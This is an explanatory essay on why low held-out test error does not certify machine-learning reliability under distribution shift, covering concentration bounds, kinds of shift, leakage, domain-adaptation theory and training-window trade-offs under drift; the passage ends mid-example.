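# Why low test error does not certify reliability when operating conditions change

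## What held-out error measures and what it leaves open

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. To spot stolen cards, a bank collects past purchases, marks each one as honest or fraudulent, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a *model* until its guesses match the marks as often as possible. The model then guesses whether new, unmarked purchases are fraudulent. Before relying on the model, the bank has to estimate how often it will be wrong. The usual estimate is the *held-out error*, or test error, which is the share of mistakes the model makes on examples that the developers kept out of training but took from the same source as the training examples.

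Developers commonly, and often correctly, treat a low held-out error as a sign that a model is ready for use. But models are also used in hospitals that supplied no data, in later years and in worse weather, and under these conditions they can make many times more mistakes than their test error suggests. This happens because of what training optimises and what a test on held-out data can measure.

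### Training, splitting and the common source

Training searches a large family of functions for one whose average error over the training examples is small. Any pattern that lowers this average helps, whether it reflects something lasting or is an accident of how people collected the data (a *spurious correlation*). Frequent cases also affect the average more than rare ones because there are more of them.

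A flexible enough model can bring its training error to zero by memorising the answers, so training error is a poor guide to performance on new data. Developers therefore set aside a random portion of the data, train on the rest, and count mistakes on the portion they set aside. Moritz Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), traces it to work on reading handwritten characters around 1960. Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs had collected 1,800 characters from 50 writers. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia, trained on the characters from 40 of the writers, tested on those from the other 10, and got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

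Bledsoe's test was harder than the random split that later became standard, because every test character came from a writer who was not in the training data. MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, is an example of the later practice. In the original government data, the training digits came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST shuffled the two groups' digits together before splitting them again. This allowed a cleaner comparison between methods, but the test no longer measured whether a model trained only on the employees' digits could read the students' digits.

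Most of the theory assumes that training examples, test examples and future cases are all independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, the *training distribution*. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. A random split makes the assumption true of the training and test data by construction, but not of future cases.

### What the score guarantees

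If the assumption holds, the guarantee is strong. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of bounded quantities. Take a fixed model, test it on *n* independent examples, and score each one as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The probability that the measured error differs from the true error by ε or more is then at most

$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 0.0136 for 10,000 test examples. So if a model has a measured error of 2% on that many examples, its true error on the same distribution is, with 95% confidence, within about 1.4 percentage points of 2%.

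The formula includes neither the size of the model nor the difficulty of the task. The proof in Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), shows why. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any classifier chosen before anyone looks at the test data. The trained model qualifies, however complicated it is, because the test data played no part in training.

For models that are rarely wrong, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious. It allows for the largest possible variance in the scores, and a model that errs 2% of the time produces much less. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, sets out a Bernstein-type bound that uses the observed variance. With 2% error on 10,000 examples, it puts the true error below about 2.4%. The difference between the two bounds grows as errors become rarer. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes a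 test meant to show that a system gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. The test takes fewer than 10,000 samples with a Chernoff bound, which is tighter near zero, but would take more than five million with Hoeffding's inequality.

Better inequalities narrow the margin, but all of these calculations assume that the examples are independent and that their distribution does not change. Because of the first assumption, Gorriz objects to reading *cross-validation* scores as if they came from separate experiments. The developer splits the data into several parts and uses each in turn as the test set, so the training sets overlap and the resulting errors are correlated. *A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) addresses the second assumption in finance, where it matters daily, and notes that learning theory always applies the inequality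 to observations from an unknown but *stationary* distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the held-out test as a kind of contract covering a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution, so it does not cover cases from elsewhere.

### When the source changes

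Suppose the model with 2% error goes into service, and in 20% of the cases it now meets there is some condition that was absent from its data: a new type of scanner, perhaps, or a road under snow. Suppose that in this condition it is wrong half the time. Its error in use is

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.6\%,$$

nearly six times the measured figure.

A larger test set from the old source would not have helped. A million examples would shrink the Hoeffding margin to about 0.14 percentage points, but that would only make the estimate of the 2% error on the old source more precise. The error in the new condition was 50%, but the same old test data are compatible with any value from 0% to 100%, which would put the overall error anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%. Narrowing that range requires either data from the new condition or an assumption about how it relates to the old ones, and the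 theoretical bounds on error after a shift all start from such an assumption. Developers can't rely on the training procedure to remove this uncertainty either, because it can return many models that have equal held-out error but behave differently elsewhere, which D'Amour and colleagues call *underspecification*.

The same arithmetic applies to realistic shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a collection of ten datasets with such shifts, treats every distribution as a weighted mixture of *domains*, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. A shift is then a change in the weights. In the snow example, a weight goes from zero to 20%, so the model faces a domain it has never seen. Weights can also change among familiar domains. One model in the paper, which identifies land use from satellite images, is right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. The same model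 would score about 53% on a stream that is nine-tenths American and one-tenth African, and about 44% on an even mixture. Both regions were in the held-out data, so checking each region separately could have revealed the problem, but a developer who looked only at the average would have missed it.

### Kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the one a model is used on. The probability of an input *x* occurring with an outcome *y* is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*). A shift can change the first factor, which is how common the input is, or the second, which is how likely the outcome is given that input.

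In *covariate shift*, the inputs change in frequency or range while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, the survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes shoppers buying different things in different seasons while thieves behave as before. Such a shift would be harmless if the model already made the best possible guess on every input, but real models don't, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out. Because training minimises an average, their mistakes can be concentrated among inputs that used to be rare, and a shift can make those inputs common.

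*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct output. Suppose thieves used to make one big purchase with a stolen card but have now learned to make a string of small ones, so small purchases that once seemed harmless are now a reason to call the customer. The model learned to treat those purchases as harmless when that was correct, and training it on more data from before the change would only reinforce what is now an error.

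Shifts also differ in speed. A *drift* is gradual, as when prices rise over several years until a grocery bill that would once have looked suspicious is normal. A *break* is abrupt. For example, a bridge closes overnight, and an app's driving-time predictions are wrong across town the next morning. Both make the environment *non-stationary*, and either can involve the inputs, their relation to the output, or both.

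Researchers define these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review by Lu and colleagues, uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution, including changes in the inputs alone. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt to standardize the terms, in 2012. They made concept drift one type of dataset shift, alongside covariate shift and *prior probability shift*. In prior probability shift, outcomes change in frequency (fraud becomes twice as common, say), but the inputs seen with each outcome keep the same distribution.

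### Other reasons for disappointment

A model can do badly in use without any shift in conditions, because it was never as good as its scores suggested. The clearest case is *overfitting*, where the model has memorised peculiarities of its training examples and its training error is far below its error on any other data. A sound held-out test detects this, which is the purpose of splitting the data.

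The test itself can be unsound. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) defines *leakage* as a breach of the separation between the information used to build a model and the examples used to evaluate it. If a hospital dataset has several scans of each patient, a random split will put scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising people it has seen before. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), their running survey has since grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably much larger, since Kapoor and Narayanan note in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most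 of the studies sampled.

A subtler leak comes from using one test set repeatedly, as Dwork and colleagues warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Each time developers check the score, they bring a little information about the test examples into their next design decision. Hardt and Recht give an extreme example in which they generate *k* models that guess yes or no at random, keep the ones that happen to beat chance on the test set, and let those vote. The combined model still has 50% error on fresh data, but its error on the old test set is lower by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, where *n* is the number of test examples. With 1,000 such models and 10,000 test examples, the measured error is roughly 43%. This is far outside the 1.4-point margin, which no longer applies because the test data helped to choose the model. Hardt and Recht add that in practice,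 researchers who reused the popular image benchmarks for years did much less damage than this worst case would suggest. Models trained on text from the open internet raise a different worry, since nobody can be sure which test questions were in the training data.

A fairly easy way to distinguish these failures from changed conditions is to test the model again on fresh examples from the *old* source, after checking that none overlap with the training data. If the error jumps, the original score was wrong. If it stays at 2% while users complain, either the conditions have changed or the problem lies in cases too rare for the test to measure.

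If a model fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect record over *n* trials is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. Medical statisticians call this the "rule of three". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, but warns that zero events do not mean zero risk. A model with no failures of some kind in 10,000 tests could therefore have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day if people use it a million times a day.

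*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. Test sets often contain few examples of a subgroup. A condition that occurs in one case in a thousand will appear in about ten of 10,000 test examples. Even if the model gets all ten right, the exact formula shows that its error rate there could still be as high as 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut is meant for samples above 30). Getting all ten wrong would raise the overall error by only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss in the average.

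Testing for very rare and very serious failures requires enormous samples. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no worse than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Waymo has since reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, so the distance is now within reach. But the calculation also requires that none of those miles involved a death, and that the cars, software and roads stayed the same throughout. A contributor to the safety engineers' mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the exercise worthwhile, because a safety claim that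 fails even under ideal conditions is plainly overoptimistic.

### What reliability adds

Kalra and Paddock use "reliability" in the engineer's sense, as the probability of driving a mile without a failure. That is still an average over the miles the cars happen to drive. People who ask whether a system is reliable usually want to know whether it will behave acceptably in all the conditions it will meet, including rare ones and those where a mistake has serious consequences.

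Average accuracy can hide which cases a model gets wrong and how serious those errors are. Two programs that sort emergency patients by urgency could each misjudge 2% of them, one making its mistakes on sprained ankles and the other on strokes. Their held-out errors would be identical, but any hospital would prefer the first. Calling either program reliable requires listing the conditions that matter, deciding how much failure is tolerable in each, and finding enough cases of each to check. Koh and colleagues partly do this by grading a model on its worst domain instead of its average. Their satellite model then scores 32.8%, though this covers only the regions with labelled images.

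## What theory can prove about conditions not yet sampled

The simplest way to relate new conditions to old ones is to measure the *total variation distance* between their probability distributions. This is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event, where an event is anything that can be true or false of a case, such as "the picture shows snow". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

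"The model gets this case wrong" is also an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than the distance:

$$\text{error in use} \le \text{error on the training distribution} + \text{total variation distance}.$$

If the error on the training distribution is 2% and the distance is 0.2, the error in use is at most 22%. The worst error in the snow example was 21.6%, close to this limit.

The bound holds for every model and every kind of shift, but developers can rarely use it because they don't know the distance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) show in *A theory of learning from different domains* that finite samples from arbitrary distributions can't be used to estimate it accurately. Two large samples of photographs will have no photograph in common even if they come from the same camera, so counting matches can't show whether conditions have shifted. The distance also includes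 changes that don't affect the model's mistakes. If a hospital's new scanner prints the date in a different corner from the old one, the distance is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% even for a model that ignores the corners. Since the distance covers outcomes as well as inputs, estimating it takes labelled cases from the new conditions, which the developer could use to measure the error directly.

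### A distance that unlabelled data can reveal

Ben-David and colleagues get round part of this problem by counting only the events that matter to the kind of model in question. They call the old distribution the *source*, S, and the new one the *target*, T. Let H be the set of functions that training can choose from. Any two functions in H disagree on some share of source cases and some share of target cases. The largest gap between these shares, over all pairs of functions, is half of what they call the HΔH-divergence, *d*. For every model *h* in H, their bound is

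$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the model's errors on the source and the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single function in H can achieve. The function that achieves it, *h\**, is the best joint model.

The proof has three steps. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where it disagrees with *h\** or where *h\** is itself wrong. The rate at which the two disagree on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, which is the sum of *h\**'s errors on the source and the target.

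Held-out data give the source error. To estimate the divergence, a developer can train a classifier to tell unlabelled old inputs from unlabelled new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues tried an approximate version on Amazon reviews. They trained models to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones by their words, using reviews of products such as books and DVDs, then tested the models on clothing reviews. The models made more mistakes when the classifier could more accurately tell the training product's reviews from the clothing reviews, so the estimate helped identify which products were better to train on.

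It was much less informative about how large the error would be. For books and for DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, which is the error of a coin flip. The full theorem also adds an allowance for having only a sample of *m* unlabelled cases from each side,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and *D* is the *VC dimension* of H, a standard measure of how rich a set of functions is. With the 1,601 dimensions of the review models and about 5,500 unlabelled reviews per product, the allowance comes to about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each product.

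### Where concept shift hides

Nobody can estimate λ without target labels, because it includes the target error of the best joint model. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source model. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, reasonably assuming that reviewers use much the same words to praise frying pans and novels.

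That is an assumption about concept shift, and it can fail without any change in the inputs. Suppose a bank's customers keep making the same mix of purchases, but one kind, making up 15% of the total, changes from honest to fraudulent. Any function gives each of these purchases a single answer, which is wrong either before or after the change, so λ is at least 15%. The divergence is zero because the mix of purchases is the same. A model that was perfect on the old data is now wrong 15% of the time, and a classifier trained to tell old purchases from new ones would find no difference.

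Some training methods try to shrink the divergence by converting old and new inputs into features that a second classifier cannot tell apart. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model has such features and low source error but still does not perform well on the target. For example, half the scans at one hospital might be dark and healthy and the other half bright and diseased, while the scanner settings at another hospital reverse dark and bright and also make every image brighter. Adjusting both sets to the same range of brightness makes the two collections indistinguishable, but a model that was perfect at the first hospital is then wrong on every scan at the second.

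### Two worlds with the same data

A cleverer procedure could not avoid the problem. Suppose there are two possible inputs, A and B, and the correct answer for each is either 0 or 1. Every old case is an A with the answer 0. In use, 80% of cases are A and 20% are B, and the developer can collect as many new cases as they like, but without labels. The correct answer for B is 0 in one possible world and 1 in another.

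The developer's data are identical in both worlds, so any training procedure returns the same model in both. If the model answers 0 for B, its error in use is 0% in the first world and 20% in the second. If it answers 1, the two figures are reversed. Answering each B by coin toss gives an average error of 10% in each world, and no procedure can guarantee a lower error in both. The held-out error is zero in every case. Both worlds also meet the definition of covariate shift, because the correct answers for A and B never change within either world.

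*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a large divergence is enough to defeat any procedure that has no target labels, even if the shift is a pure covariate shift and λ is small. For samples of any size, some labelling of the inputs gives the procedure an error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half. A large λ has the same effect when the divergence is small. The paper's example of this second case uses evenly spaced points on a line. The old data are the odd-numbered points, which all have the answer 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points, which all have the answer 1. The model may only cut the line once, answering 1 to the left of the cut and 0 to the right. Every stretch of the line contains nearly equal shares of old and new points, so the divergence is tiny. But the best model on the old data answers 0 almost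 everywhere and gets almost every new case wrong.

Collecting data from more places does not necessarily help either. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) considers diagnostic models trained at large research hospitals and used on rural patients. If the hospitals' populations are all alike and the rural one is different, data from another hospital add nothing. The paper therefore settles for a relative guarantee: on rural patients, the trained model must do nearly as well as the worst of the functions that have low error at every hospital. This guarantee is strong if all those functions work well on rural patients, but it guarantees little if any of them fails badly.

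Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, labelled rural patients do not reduce the amount of hospital data needed for training unless there are enough of them to train on alone. Checking a finished model takes much less data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 randomly chosen and labelled rural patients are enough to estimate its error rate among all rural patients to within 4.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

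### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Under pure covariate shift, old data can give the error in use as long as every kind of input that occurs in use also occurred in the old data. This is the *overlap* condition. The method is *importance weighting*, which counts each old case in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

$$\text{error in use} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[\,w(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{h(x)\ne y\}\,\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

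Suppose 2% of the old test cases had snow and 20% of the new ones do, and the model is wrong on 50% of snowy cases and 1% of the others. Its held-out error is about 2%. To match the new conditions, each snowy case gets a weight of 10 and each other case a weight of about 0.82. The weighted error is then 10.8%, which is the correct figure for the new conditions.

Weighting the cases makes the estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb divides the number of cases by the average squared weight. By this rule, the 10,000 weighted test cases here give about as much precision as 3,800 unweighted ones. If only one old case in a thousand had snow, that number would fall to about 250. If none had snow, the weight would be infinite and there would be no snowy cases to apply it to. In practice developers must also estimate the weights. A detailed photograph almost never occurs twice, so overlap is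 only useful if we also assume that similar inputs have similar answers. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those cases can be unlabelled.

Weighting can do harm if the relation between input and outcome changes too. Ben-David and colleagues show this in *Impossibility Theorems* with a pair of tasks. In the first, the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. The model again makes a single cut, answering 1 below it and 0 above. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training puts the cut at 0.7, which gets only 10% of old cases wrong but every new case wrong. Weighted training uses only the old cases above 0.9, so it moves the cut to 1 and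 gets every new case right. The second task is the same except that the correct answer for the new inputs is now 0. The developer's data haven't changed, so both procedures return the same models as before, but now the ordinary model is always right and the weighted one always wrong.

A developer can instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. If the total variation distance between the old and new conditions is at most 0.05, the model with 2% error has at most 7% error in use. Another version assumes that the new conditions are a mixture of domains already sampled, each unchanged, so the error in use cannot exceed the error in the worst domain. For Koh and colleagues' satellite model, that maximum is 67.2%. Both versions require knowledge from outside the data. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, consider it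 difficult or impossible to find out how badly real data violate such assumptions. Theories of gradual drift assume a limit on the change in each period instead of on the total change.

*Invariance* allows shifts of any size but assumes that some relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) proposes that the direct causes of an outcome have such a relation to it, because their influence does not change when other things in the environment do. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt set out the resulting guarantee. If the data include all the direct causes, and the shift does not alter the mechanism that produces the outcome, no predictor has a lower worst-case error than one based on those causes.

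This protection means giving up other useful information. Symptoms do not cause an illness, but a doctor who ignored them would diagnose badly. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, simulate the trade-off with an outcome

$$y = ax + s\,br + \text{noise},$$

where *x* is the causal input, *r* stands for the non-causal ones, and *s* is 1 in training but can change later. Take a single *r* that is independent of *x*, and let *r* and the noise both have variance 1. A model that uses only *x* has a mean squared error of $1+s^2b^2$, and a model that uses both has $1+(1-s)^2b^2$. The causal model is therefore better only when *s* falls below 1/2, after the other relation has lost more than half its strength.

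Real shifts may rarely be that extreme. Nastl and Hardt compared models using all available features with models using only causal features on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting income or diabetes. The models using all features were more accurate in the new domain on every task. Machlanski and colleagues reply that the relation between many supposedly causal features and the outcome changed markedly between domains, while many non-causal features had a stable relation to it. This explains the result but does not make the method work on these tasks. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory is sound but its assumptions are unlikely to hold for such data.

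Finding the stable relations automatically can also require many training environments. *Invariant risk minimization* looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses this method with unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, it succeeds only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features, so images whose backgrounds vary in 100 independent ways would require at least 101 environments. In the non-linear case, a model can be almost identical to the ideal one on the training environments and still have nearly zero accuracy where the unstable correlations reverse.

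Another way to get a guarantee is to allow the training procedure to return no model. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the procedure receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old, it must return a model with high probability, and any model it returns must have low error on the new cases. With A and B, it would return no model if B made up a large enough share of the new cases. The guarantee requires no assumption about the new inputs, but one function must still give the right answers in both settings. Otherwise the guaranteed error grows with λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Their fast procedures cover simple models such as linear separators and decision trees, with training inputs from particular distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with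 Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A bound of 22% is a poor forecast of what will usually happen, because real shifts are not chosen to make a particular model fail. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare situations, so they average the error over a probability distribution on possible worlds. If the answer for B matches the answer for A in 95% of worlds, a model that answers 0 for both has an expected error of 1%, far below the worst case of 20%.

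This average is a better guide for someone who deploys many models and can tolerate an occasional failure. But in any one world the error is either 0% or 20%, not 1%, and the 95% probability of no reversal needs a justification. If that justification is experience, 20 earlier shifts without a reversal are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reversal rate of up to 14%. Even that figure assumes that the next shift comes from the same source as the earlier ones, just as held-out error assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases.

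Rosenfeld and Garg note that if the true answers were as unfavorable to the model as possible, its accuracy after a shift would be 0%, which practically never happens. So they search only among simple classifiers, linear ones on the network's internal features, for one that agrees with the model on old data and disagrees with it as often as possible on new data. They then assume that the true answers are no worse for the model than this classifier's would be. The resulting bound held in nearly all their tests on image datasets, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The exceptions came from networks trained to make old and new features look alike, because such training also makes it harder to find a classifier that disagrees only on the new data.

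## How theory relates training history and model complexity

A developer whose data come from a changing environment has to choose a *training window*, which is how far back the training data go. A window that is too short contains too few examples to determine a good model, while one that is too long includes many examples from conditions that no longer exist. Flexible models need more examples than simple ones, so the best window depends on the model. We can use learning theory to work out how the best window varies with the model if we assume a limit on how much the data distribution changes from one step to the next.

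### The best window under gradual drift

Suppose one labelled example arrives at each step and a model trains on the latest *r* of them. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) measures the change between two distributions by their *discrepancy*, which is the largest difference between the error rates that any one function in the class has under the two distributions. The discrepancy never exceeds the total variation distance, and it is unaffected by changes that don't alter any function's error rate.

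Let *D* now stand for the largest discrepancy allowed between one step and the next. An example that is *t* steps old comes from a distribution at most *tD* away from the current one, so the average distance over the window is at most about *rD*/2. The function that training picks may do worse now than it did on the window, by up to *rD*/2. The function that is best now may have done worse on the window than it does now, again by up to *rD*/2, and so not been picked. Together, these two differences add up to as much as *rD*.

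The limited number of examples adds an error of order $\sqrt{v/r}$, where *v* is the VC dimension of the class. Leaving out constants, the bound is

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{\frac{v}{r}} + rD.$$

The excess error is how much more often the trained model is wrong on current cases than the best function in its class. The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

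$$r^* = \left(\frac{v}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{bound} = 3r^*D = 3\left(\frac{vD}{4}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.9\,(vD)^{1/3}.$$

Peter Bartlett introduced the limit on drift per step in 1992. Philip Long showed that the $(vD)^{1/3}$ rate is achievable, and Rakesh Barve and Long proved that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They measured drift by a version of total variation distance. Using Mohri and Muñoz Medina's discrepancy instead makes the bound tighter.

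With *D* = 0.00001, the error rate of a fixed model can change by at most one percentage point in 1,000 steps. The bound then takes these values:

| VC dimension | Window | √(v/r) | rD | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,900 (best) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 13,600 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 13,600 (best) | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

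The class with a VC dimension of 1,000 needs a window nearly five times as long as the simpler class does, and even then its bound is nearly five times as high. If the distribution were fixed, enough data would bring either bound arbitrarily close to zero. Under drift, each bound has a floor that only slower drift or a simpler class can lower. Because of the cube root, halving that floor requires an eightfold reduction in either the drift rate or the VC dimension.

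Held-out error does not show the harm from a window that is too long. If the developer sets aside a random part of the window for testing, the test examples are as old, on average, as the training examples. The score estimates the model's average error over the window, and the model's current error can be higher by up to *rD*/2. That limit is about 1.5 percentage points for the window of 2,900 examples and 50 for the window of 100,000. A longer window supplies more test examples, which makes the estimate more precise, but the average error it estimates moves further from the current error.

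### Finding the window without knowing the drift

A developer can calculate the best window only if *D* is known, which it rarely is. *D* is also often impossible to estimate, because each step's distribution supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give a procedure that does not require *D*.

The procedure starts with a window of one example and repeatedly tests whether to double it. At each stage, it compares the latest *r* examples with the latest 2*r* by finding the function in the class whose error rate differs most between the two sets. If that difference is at most four times the statistical allowance for *r* examples, which is roughly $\sqrt{v/r}$, the window doubles. Otherwise, the procedure stops and returns *r*.

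This works because doubling the window lowers the statistical error by a known amount, and the difference between the two sets bounds the drift error that the older half can add. If the difference is too large to be noise, some distribution in the longer window is far from the current one. Every longer window also contains that distribution, so there is no point in looking further back.

Checking every function separately would be impossible, but classification allows a shortcut. The procedure reverses the answers on the newer half of the 2*r* examples and finds the function with the lowest error on this altered set. If conditions have not changed, a function that is right about the older half is wrong about the altered newer half, so the lowest error is close to 1/2. If the correct answers reversed between the halves, one function can be right about both halves of the altered set. Provided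 that the class includes the opposite of each of its functions, the required difference is 1/2 minus this lowest error.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor, plus a very small extra term, of the bound for the best window chosen with full knowledge of the drift. If there is no drift, the window keeps doubling until the data run out, and the usual guarantee for a fixed distribution returns. They also prove a lower bound. For any procedure, there is a sequence of distributions on which its excess error is, with probability at least 1/8, of the same order as

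$$\min_r\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{r}}+\Delta_r\right),$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the largest discrepancy allowed between the current distribution and any in the latest *r* steps.

The procedure can do much better than the cube-root rate because this expression uses the distance from the present instead of adding up the changes at every step. In one of Mazzetto and Upfal's examples, two small groups of inputs alternate in having the opposite of their current answers. The distribution changes by *D* at every step, but no past distribution is more than *D* from the current one. With *D* = 0.001, a window chosen from *D* alone gives a bound of order 0.1. The adaptive procedure can use the whole history, and with enough data its bound is of order 0.001.

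The constants are large enough to matter in practice. The difference between the two sets can never exceed 1/2, because the newer examples make up half of the longer window. If the allowance is exactly $\sqrt{v/r}$, the threshold stays above 1/2 until *r* exceeds 64*v*. With *v* = 10, the procedure would miss even a complete reversal of the correct answers if it happened fewer than 640 steps ago, and would keep training mostly on examples from before the reversal. The theorem still holds, because it multiplies the statistical error by 21 and so guarantees nothing useful for such short windows. With a lower threshold, the procedure would detect the reversal sooner, but the proof would no longer apply.

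The exact comparison is also computationally hard for many classes of functions, although Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation of known accuracy is enough. The developer must also know the complexity of the class in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this requirement for the simpler task of estimating how often each item in a list occurs, such as each product in an online shop. The earlier procedure needs a fixed list of known length, but shops add and drop products. The new one estimates the complexity from the sales, so it can use a shorter window than the length of the list would suggest if a few products account for most purchases.

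### Counting what a simple model misses

The bounds above compare a model with the best function in its own class, so making the class richer can only raise them. But developers choose a richer class because its best function may be much better. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, include this benefit by comparing the model with the best possible predictor of any kind. They measure mean squared error, and their bound has three parts:

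$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f) \lesssim \underbrace{\min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{M^2\left(\rho_n(F)+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}_{\text{statistical uncertainty}} + \underbrace{M^2\max_{s}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_s,P_{\text{now}})}_{\text{non-stationarity}}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $\mathcal{E}$ is how much its error exceeds the best possible predictor's, *n* is the number of training examples, *M* limits the size of outcomes and predictions, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. The term $\rho_n(F)$, a *local Rademacher complexity*, reflects how well the near-best functions in the class can fit noise. For linear models with *d* inputs, it is at most proportional to *d*/*n*. The last part is the total variation distance between the current distribution and the most different one in the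 window.

A richer model class reduces the error from models being too simple, but increases the error from estimating them with limited data. A longer training window reduces this estimation error, but can increase the error from using outdated data. The window and the model class therefore have to be chosen together, and Capponi and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing them from past data. They apply it to stock returns, where during recessions simple models trained on recent months often beat flexible ones trained on all past data.

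They illustrate the trade-off with an outcome that depends on a single input *x*, spread evenly between 0 and 1:

$$y = c_t x + \gamma\sin(2\pi x) + \text{noise}.$$

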